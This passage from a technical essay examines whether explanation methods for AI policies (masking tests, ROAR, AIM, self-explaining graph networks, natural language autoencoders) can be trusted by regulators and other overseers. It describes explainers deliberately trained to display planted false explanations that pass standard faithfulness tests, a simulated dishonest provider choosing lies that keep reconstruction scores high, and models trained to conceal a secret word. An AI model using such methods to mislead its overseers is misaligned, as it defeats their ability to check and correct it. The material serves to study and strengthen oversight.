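Carter and colleagues argue that the classifier's confidence in the dots reflects real patterns in the data, rather than just overconfidence on strange inputs. They trained new classifiers on only the kept 5% of pixels and tested them on the kept 5% of new photographs. One type of network reached 92.49% accuracy this way, against 92.52% with whole photographs. Random sets of pixels of the same size gave about 50%. If classifiers do rely on such patterns, a faithful mask should look like nonsense, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would hide this reliance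 from an overseer.

The retraining result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the pixels' positions may reveal the class. Carter and colleagues chose the pixels in each photograph, including the test photographs, to preserve the class that the original classifier predicted from the whole picture. A new classifier could learn which arrangements of pixels go with which class and make little use of their colours. Training another network on the positions alone would show how much of the 92.49% came from the positions.

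Another of their results fits either account. One network classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different starting weights, was only 25.8% accurate on them. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own. Alternatively, the networks may differ mainly in how they respond to blanks, as the two versions of the two-light policy do.

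### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the pixels an explanation method ranks highest, trains new classifiers on the altered pictures, and scores the method by how much accuracy falls. They tested it on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information. Without retraining, the worst possible ranking quickly lowered accuracy and so looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained. On photographs, ROAR scored many popular methods no better than a random ranking.

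Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifiers differ from the one being explained, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original classifier too. *GANMEX* (2020) instead describes ROAR as indicating whether a method finds the key features of the data set.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple case in which the ROAR test scores a useless explanation above an accurate one. The input is two coins, and the correct label is always the first coin. Some models rely on the first coin and others on the second. An accurate explanation marks whichever coin the model relies on, while a useless one always marks the first. The useless explanation scores higher because removing the first coin always destroys the information about the label.

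A similar effect appeared in photographs when researchers blurred finished saliency maps. The blurring used neither the picture nor the classifier, so it could not add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurred maps remove pixels in solid blocks, which a network can't easily fill in from the surrounding pixels. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half of the pixels were missing at random and 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was missing. A ROAR score therefore partly measures the shape of the mask.

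ROAR could reveal more about the original policy if the new networks learned to predict the policy's choices instead of the correct labels. If even an ideal network could not recover those choices without the marked parts of the input, then two inputs that differ only in those parts must lead to different choices, so the policy depends on at least some of what was marked. In practice, a network could also fail because it was trained badly. If the network did recover the choices, the policy might still have used the marked parts, because other parts may contain the same information.

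### Training the policy itself with masks

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model that people will use on masked inputs as well as real ones. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label and most of its words hidden. Across six data sets, this lowered accuracy on unmasked texts by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

Training with masks also made many explanations look worse. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a random search found small sets of words that left ordinary models about 1.5 points more confident than the whole text did. The same search on models trained with masks found sets that left them about 15 points less confident. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a set of words that happens to push confidence to an extreme in an ordinary model. They still recommend models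 trained with masks, which seems right, because the better scores on ordinary models depend on such accidents.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea. In each training step they leave half of the texts whole and hide a random share of the words in the rest, anywhere from none to all. On 16 data sets, accuracy on whole texts did not fall, although training took about twice as long and sometimes failed on artificial tasks. They also test statistically whether the network's internal values on masked texts fall within the range seen on similarly masked validation texts. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it does not prove that the inputs are familiar.

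Madsen and colleagues measure the same model that a developer would deploy, which neither ROAR nor EVAL-X can do. But their approach can't explain a policy already in use, because the extra training produces a different policy. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which fine-tunes a model so that masked inputs are more familiar to it, has the same limit. Madsen and colleagues worked only with language models that had already learned to fill in missing words, and they leave other kinds to future work.

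Training a policy on masked inputs doesn't make its masked runs resemble real ones, either. Suppose this training teaches the two-light policy to give the best possible guess from whatever it can see, with all eight states equally common. In the test state, a alone and b alone each give "go" a probability of 0.75, so b, which the policy never read, is again as good an explanation as a, which it followed. Removing a lowers the confidence by 0.5, but removing both a and the sign, the two inputs the policy read, lowers it by only 0.25, the same as removing b and the sign. The policy's responses to blanks are no longer arbitrary, but they describe what the visible inputs predict, as EVAL-X's do, and the policy may still work exactly as it did before on whole inputs.

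### Replacing inputs with adversarial values

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) leave the model unchanged and look for a better fill value. An attack algorithm slightly alters every part of the input in whatever direction most increases the model's error. AIM then copies the marked parts of the altered input into the original. If a ranking is faithful, copying the highest-ranked parts should do more damage than copying the lowest-ranked ones. Hsieh and colleagues set the size of the alterations so that copying everything reduces accuracy to about chance.

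One study compared three ways of masking inputs, which were AIM, zeros, and interpolation, which fills a gap from its surroundings. It used photographs, sound and recordings of brain activity, and tested which explanation method scored as most faithful for each of six kinds of input. The top-scoring method was the same under zeros and interpolation in four of the six cases, but under AIM it differed from both in all six. If an overseer chose an explanation method by its faithfulness score, the choice would therefore depend on how the inputs were masked.

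To test which fill value is more trustworthy, Hsieh and colleagues scored random rankings, for which the difference in damage should be zero. On time windows of brain recordings, the difference was 0.126 with zeros, 0.006 with interpolation and 0.003 with AIM. For each fill value, they also checked whether removing the most important parts first gave the same ranking of explanation methods as removing the least important parts first. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings, but interpolation was more consistent than AIM on all three ImageNet classifiers. They caution that a consistent fill value can still be biased, for instance because it leaves some of the evidence in place.

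For the original policy, AIM does identify which marked parts contribute to one particular harmful change, but the result depends on which change the attack finds. At the junction, an attack might find the state with a red left light, (0, 1, 1). Copying a from that state stops the vehicle, while copying b or the sign does nothing, because their values are the same in both states. If the attack instead found (1, 0, 0), copying a would do nothing, while copying b and the sign together would stop the vehicle. Both results are correct but incomplete. The attack also chooses the altered values for the harm they do, so it may exploit sensitivities that never matter on real inputs.

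### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Unnatural inputs can sometimes reveal what natural ones can't. For example, if the sensor for the right light fails, the second program gets stuck because it looks at both lights first, while the two-light policy can still follow a "left" sign. A neural network rarely gets stuck this way. It computes an output from whatever number replaces the missing reading, so an overseer can't tell whether the network ignored that number or treated it as a real reading.

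Tests on policies with known rules would provide the clearest evidence. Hsieh and colleagues suggest controlled tests with known relevant inputs as a next step. Researchers could train networks to follow rules like the one at the junction, check the networks' internal values to confirm that they do, and count how often the masks made with each fill value contain the inputs that the network used. The tests should include networks that reach the same choices through different steps, because masks that only predict the choice would fail on those.

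For a policy that drives from a camera, an overseer could compare masked frames with realistic edits in a simulator. If hiding a traffic light usually affects the steering in the same way as redrawing the scene with that light changed or absent, then masking is an easy and reasonable substitute for realistic edits for that policy, fill value and kind of scene. The same comparison could resolve Carter and colleagues' puzzle about networks that don't respond to one another's pixels. Realistic changes to the patterns two networks rely on should affect the networks differently if those patterns differ, and similarly if the networks differ only in how they handle blanks.

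## Whether an overseer can detect a misleading explanation

Comparing masked frames with redrawn scenes requires a simulator and permission to run the policy freely. A developer has both, but an overseer such as a regulator, insurer or customer may receive only the policy's choices, each with an explanation from the company that trained both the policy and the explainer.

The misleading masks described so far were mostly accidents of training. But whoever trains an explainer can also make it mislead on purpose, for instance to hide that a lending policy uses an applicant's sex. Deliberate failures are harder to detect than accidental ones, because the trainer can run the overseer's usual tests on the explainer and adjust it until it passes.

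### Irrelevant nodes as perfect explanations

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, studied both kinds of failure in self-explaining graph networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the network sorts graphs into classes. Its extractor e looks at the whole graph G and picks out a small part R, which serves as the explanation. Its classifier g then chooses the class from R:

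R = e(G), class = g(R).

The extractor is an explainer and the classifier is a predictor trained with it, but here the two together are also the policy. People often call such networks interpretable by design because the class depends on the part the network displays.

In one of their data sets, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that are connected to nothing. The correct class is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. The extractor can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the class from the colour of that node alone. The network is always right, but its explanations only encode the answer, using nodes that have no bearing on the class. Swapping green and violet would work equally well, so the same node could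 "explain" opposite classes in two equally accurate networks.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this problem can occur in five published designs. They define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. Suppose an anchor set exists, the graph determines the correct class, and the extractor marks each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Then all five designs can reach the lowest possible expected loss while showing only anchor nodes. The training objective therefore doesn't favor an honest explanation, though the theorem doesn't imply that training will produce a dishonest one.

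To test whether someone could plant these explanations, Azzolin and colleagues chose an irrelevant explanation for each class and trained networks to display it while still classifying correctly. They used three network designs and four data sets: the coloured nodes, handwritten digits, molecules, and sentences labelled by sentiment. The planted explanations were background pixels for digits and punctuation marks for sentences. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the networks' explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92%. Accuracy never fell by more than two points compared with normal training.

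For one design on digits, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 94.7%. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that passing the answer through the explanation can make the task easier to learn. If so, a developer who cares only about accuracy might end up with a network that does this without intending to deceive anyone. Azzolin and colleagues also planted explanations that closely matched what people expected, though the networks relied on other attributes too. An overseer who judged those explanations by how sensible they looked would have approved them.

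### How often standard tests rejected them

The planted explanations are known to be false, so they make a good benchmark for tests of faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues allowed each test 50 changes per graph. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any change altered the class, and a necessity test rejected it if any change left the class the same. The table gives the percentage of false explanations that each test rejected, as a range over the three designs.

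| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything but the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Remove the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Swap the rest for that of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Remove random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

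Swapping the rest of the graph exposed nearly every false explanation for digits and molecules, but almost none for coloured nodes. An overseer who had validated the test only on molecules would have trusted it too much with coloured nodes.

A false explanation can pass in the coloured-node example. Removing edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes, so the class stays the same. Removing everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes. That counts as a tie, so the extractor shows the green node again and the class is still 0.

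The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues propose, isn't limited to one kind of removal. It considers every graph G′ that contains the explanation and is itself part of the original graph:

EST(R, G) = the largest distance between the outputs for G and G′, over all R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

A score of zero means that no deletion outside the explanation changes the output. For the green node, deleting enough red nodes while keeping the blue ones would change the class and show that the explanation is misleading. Large graphs have too many parts to try them all, so the test tries a sample. Its rejection rate kept rising with more samples, to about 65%, while other tests either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%.

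At the junction, when deleted inputs are set to zero, EST correctly rejects the mask that keeps only b, because restoring the sign makes the vehicle stop. It accepts the mask that keeps a and c, the inputs that the two-light policy read, but it also accepts the mask that keeps a and b. In three of the four states where the vehicle stops, it accepts an empty mask, because no deletion there can produce "go".

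EST can also reject a sound explanation when the partial graph is an out-of-distribution input. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to miss a false explanation. That priority is reasonable for an overseer, but it makes the rejection rates in the table hard to interpret on their own, because a test that rejected every explanation would score 100%. A normally trained network whose explanations marked the digit itself provides better evidence, because EST rejected only 2.4% of those explanations.

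The test also passes explanations that include everything relevant along with a good deal that is irrelevant, as Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge. One of their networks marked every sentence in full, and EST rejected none of its explanations.

### False explanations that nobody planted

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the same designs normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. On the coloured nodes, all three reached at least 98% accuracy, but EST rejected 59% to 87% of their explanations. Some explanations consisted of the green and violet nodes.

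Results on the other data sets depended on the design. On digits, a design called GSAT marked the digit, while another, SMGNN, marked background pixels. EST rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations, although SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digits correctly. SMGNN did well on sentences, where it marked words that express emotion and EST rejected only 4.3% of its explanations. A third design, DIR, could keep only 10% of each sentence and marked punctuation and common function words, but it still classified 82.5% of the sentences correctly.

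An overseer therefore can't approve a design once and rely on it for every task, and high accuracy doesn't show that the explanations are sound. Strong pressure to keep explanations small may contribute to misleading ones, as it did with the one-pixel masks, but these experiments didn't isolate its effect.

### When the auditor can't choose the inputs

EST requires running the network on altered inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor with less access, who can obtain only a model's decisions and their explanations. The auditor, who might be a group of users pooling the decisions and explanations they received, checks whether the two are consistent.

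Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study local explanations, which describe how a model behaves in a small region around one input. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that income decides the outcome for people in similar circumstances. To check this, an auditor needs decisions about other people in that region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, a million randomly chosen cases will include about one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries an auditor needs. Auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large, but in practice they are often far too small. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* concludes that an auditor limited to individual decisions and their explanations cannot check the explanations when inputs are as complex as those of modern machine learning. Even an explanation that matches every decision in its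 region could mislead in some other way.

Masks are an extreme case, since a mask on its own describes only one input. A strict sufficient reason covers more. "The left light is green and the sign says left" applies to two of the eight states at the junction, and an auditor could refute it by finding a single case in the vehicle's records where both were true and the vehicle stopped. An overseer who can't run the policy should therefore ask for rules that cover many recorded cases. Complex policies may not have many such rules. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations added after training can be informative only when the function they explain is simple.

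### Flagging an explainer's own mistakes

Accidental errors are easier for a developer to catch. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) studied explainers trained to imitate SHAP, a slower explanation method. The imitation sometimes fails. When a classifier rated a lukewarm pizza review as negative, SHAP highlighted "not amazing", but the trained explainer highlighted "Better than" instead.

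They propose two warning signs. The first is how much the explanations of an input differ when the explainer is trained many times from different random starts, 20 in their experiments. The second is the explainer's error as predicted from the input by another network. The user decides what share of explanations to accept unchanged, and the method blends the rest with the results of a slower calculation that runs the model itself.

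Both signs worked fairly well. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues kept only the half of the explanations that looked safest, the average squared error fell from 0.014 to 0.003 for predicting income and from 0.032 to 0.007 for detecting toxic text. For predicting how widely people share news articles, it fell only from 0.032 to 0.025.

These errors are measured against SHAP's output, so the method can't detect a case where SHAP itself misrepresents the model. Disagreement between explainers reveals only mistakes that vary between training runs. Twenty explainers trained to find the smallest mask at the junction would all keep b, and twenty trained to display the same planted explanation would also agree. The method therefore helps a developer who wants accurate explanations, but it gives an overseer little protection against a developer who is willing to mislead.

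### Explainers that write sentences

Explainers for language models can write text instead of marking inputs. A language model processes each token of its input as long lists of numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a way to translate one such list into English. Anthropic, which produced the work, has used the method to audit its Claude models before release.

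The method uses two modified copies of the language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces an activation ĥ. Training lowers the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so it favors texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Anthropic measures reconstruction by the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Its verbalizer and reconstructor pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

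This is the sufficiency test with a text in place of the mask and an activation in place of the choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the method as replacing the code that an autoencoder normally learns with an English description. The two networks learn together, as in L2X, so they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective makes the text readable or true. To keep it readable, they first train both networks on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and they penalise large departures from that starting point. In some early experiments without this initial training, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

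The two-light policy shows why perfect reconstruction wouldn't be enough. Its inputs determine all its activations, so a text that only listed the values of a, b and c would let a good reconstructor rebuild any activation exactly. The text would be true, but it wouldn't show which light the vehicle obeyed.

### Good reconstruction with false claims

In practice the explanations also contain many false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model compare each claim with the text the explained model had been reading. For the four explainers that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three incorrect names.

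The same explanations contained enough information for a language model that saw nothing else to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. When Lek and colleagues trained new explainers, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose along with reconstruction quality. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily wrong about the activation, because a model can represent something that its text never mentions. The percentage of unsupported claims therefore doesn't directly measure how often an explainer is wrong about the model, although it's hard to believe that the model represented the invented names.

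Dingeto tested the reconstruction score in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) by changing each of 1,517 specific claims from one released explainer to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the text alone. If the score depends on a claim, changing that claim should lower it. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance, but only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present, the same kind of test detected it only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the text hardly affected the score, but hiding its content words ruined it. The score evidently reflects the general subject, and gives an overseer little reason to believe any particular detail.

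A 2026 forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, describes a more drastic experiment, in which Claude wrote deliberately false starting summaries. The resulting explainer reached 0.68 of variance explained, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The scores may be close partly because both explainers usually quoted the last token correctly. An explainer trained on only the paragraph about that token reached 0.67. Even for the normal explainer, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

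The post also reports a result in the method's favour. When every starting summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", training removed the sentence within 100 steps. Training removes material that doesn't help reconstruction, but it can leave in a false statement that does help.

Private codes seem to be a smaller problem so far. Dingeto found them in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content was known exactly. In these runs, the reconstructor relied on false wording. A reconstructor trained without that verbalizer's texts did so in 8% to 23% of cases, compared with 53% to 89% for the original, but still relied on true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their much larger explainers for codes by shuffling the points in a text or translating it into French. These changes made reconstruction only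 slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a code.

### Evidence that the texts help

The strongest evidence in favour comes from a test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which an automated auditor had to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explainer's texts and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

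In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

They also tested some explanations by intervening in the model. While Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet, an explanation indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, because the test changed the model's behaviour and didn't rely on the reconstruction score.

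Other experiments recovered information that a model wouldn't or couldn't give. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models. The explainer's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the trained models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer facts such as a writer's native language. It did better when given explanations of its own activations than when given the writer's text. They also reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones.

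One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to the question an overseer would ask. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark beside one option hinted at a wrong answer. When it answered incorrectly, the explainer's output was supposed to show whether the mark had influenced the answer. None of their improvements to the explainer helped with this, and neither did training beyond the first 100 rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, and cite earlier research in which similar explainers were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An overseer who wants to learn whether a hint mattered would do better to remove it and run the model again, which is how Bazzani and Mossing established the right answers for their test.

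### Checking a text against the model

An overseer who can read a model's activations can check some claims without the reconstructor by using a probe. This is a simple classifier fitted to detect one fact from the activations, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. Probes work only if the model stores the fact in a form they can detect. Dingeto's method, RECAP, therefore trains the model itself to keep chosen facts detectable. On a small language model trained this way, an independent probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training.

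Dingeto also simulated a dishonest provider who replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, choosing the lies that kept the reconstruction score highest. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a lie, so the score was nearly useless against such a provider. The probe still ranked 95% of pairs correctly on the model trained with RECAP, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

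This protection covers only facts chosen before training, and nobody can add it to a finished model. It also shows what the model stores, which may differ from what the model uses. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

### The access an overseer would need

Each further kind of access allows a test that the previous ones don't.

| The overseer can | Test | What could still go undetected |
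|---|---|---|
| See choices and explanations | Look for recorded cases that break a stated rule | Explanations that apply to almost no other case |
| Run the policy on chosen inputs | Change what the explanation includes and what it leaves out | Different steps that lead to the same choices |
| Run the explainer as well | Hold the visible values fixed and check whether the choice of mask carries extra information | Misleading output on inputs nobody tried |
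| Train a second explainer or reconstructor | Check whether the explanation works only for the original pair | Errors that both training runs share |
| Read and change internal values | Probe for a claimed fact, then alter it and watch the choice | Routes through the network that nobody proposed |

For most overseers, being able to run the policy on inputs they choose probably matters most, because it lets them test an explanation without trusting the explainer. They also need assurance that the policy they are testing is the one in use.

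An overseer can judge an explainer more easily than a single explanation. Suppose a test rejects half of a bad explainer's explanations and one in 40 of a good explainer's. One rejection proves little, but over 40 inputs the test would reject about 20 explanations from the bad explainer and one from the good one. A planted failure may be rarer, though. If an explainer misleads on only one input in a thousand, a random sample of 40 has about a 4% chance of including one of those inputs. The overseer should therefore also pick inputs where somebody would have a motive to conceal something, such as refused loans or near-collisions, without announcing them in advance.

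The overseer also needs to know how often the chosen test is wrong. The experiments by Azzolin and colleagues suggest a way to measure this. A separate team trains some explainers to mislead and others whose explanations are known to be sound, on the same task and with the same kind of policy, and the overseer counts how many of each the test rejects. For the vehicle, the set should include a policy that reads the sign first and another that compares the lights first, each paired with the other's explanation. If the test accepts these swapped explanations, the overseer can't use it to determine which inputs the vehicle reads.
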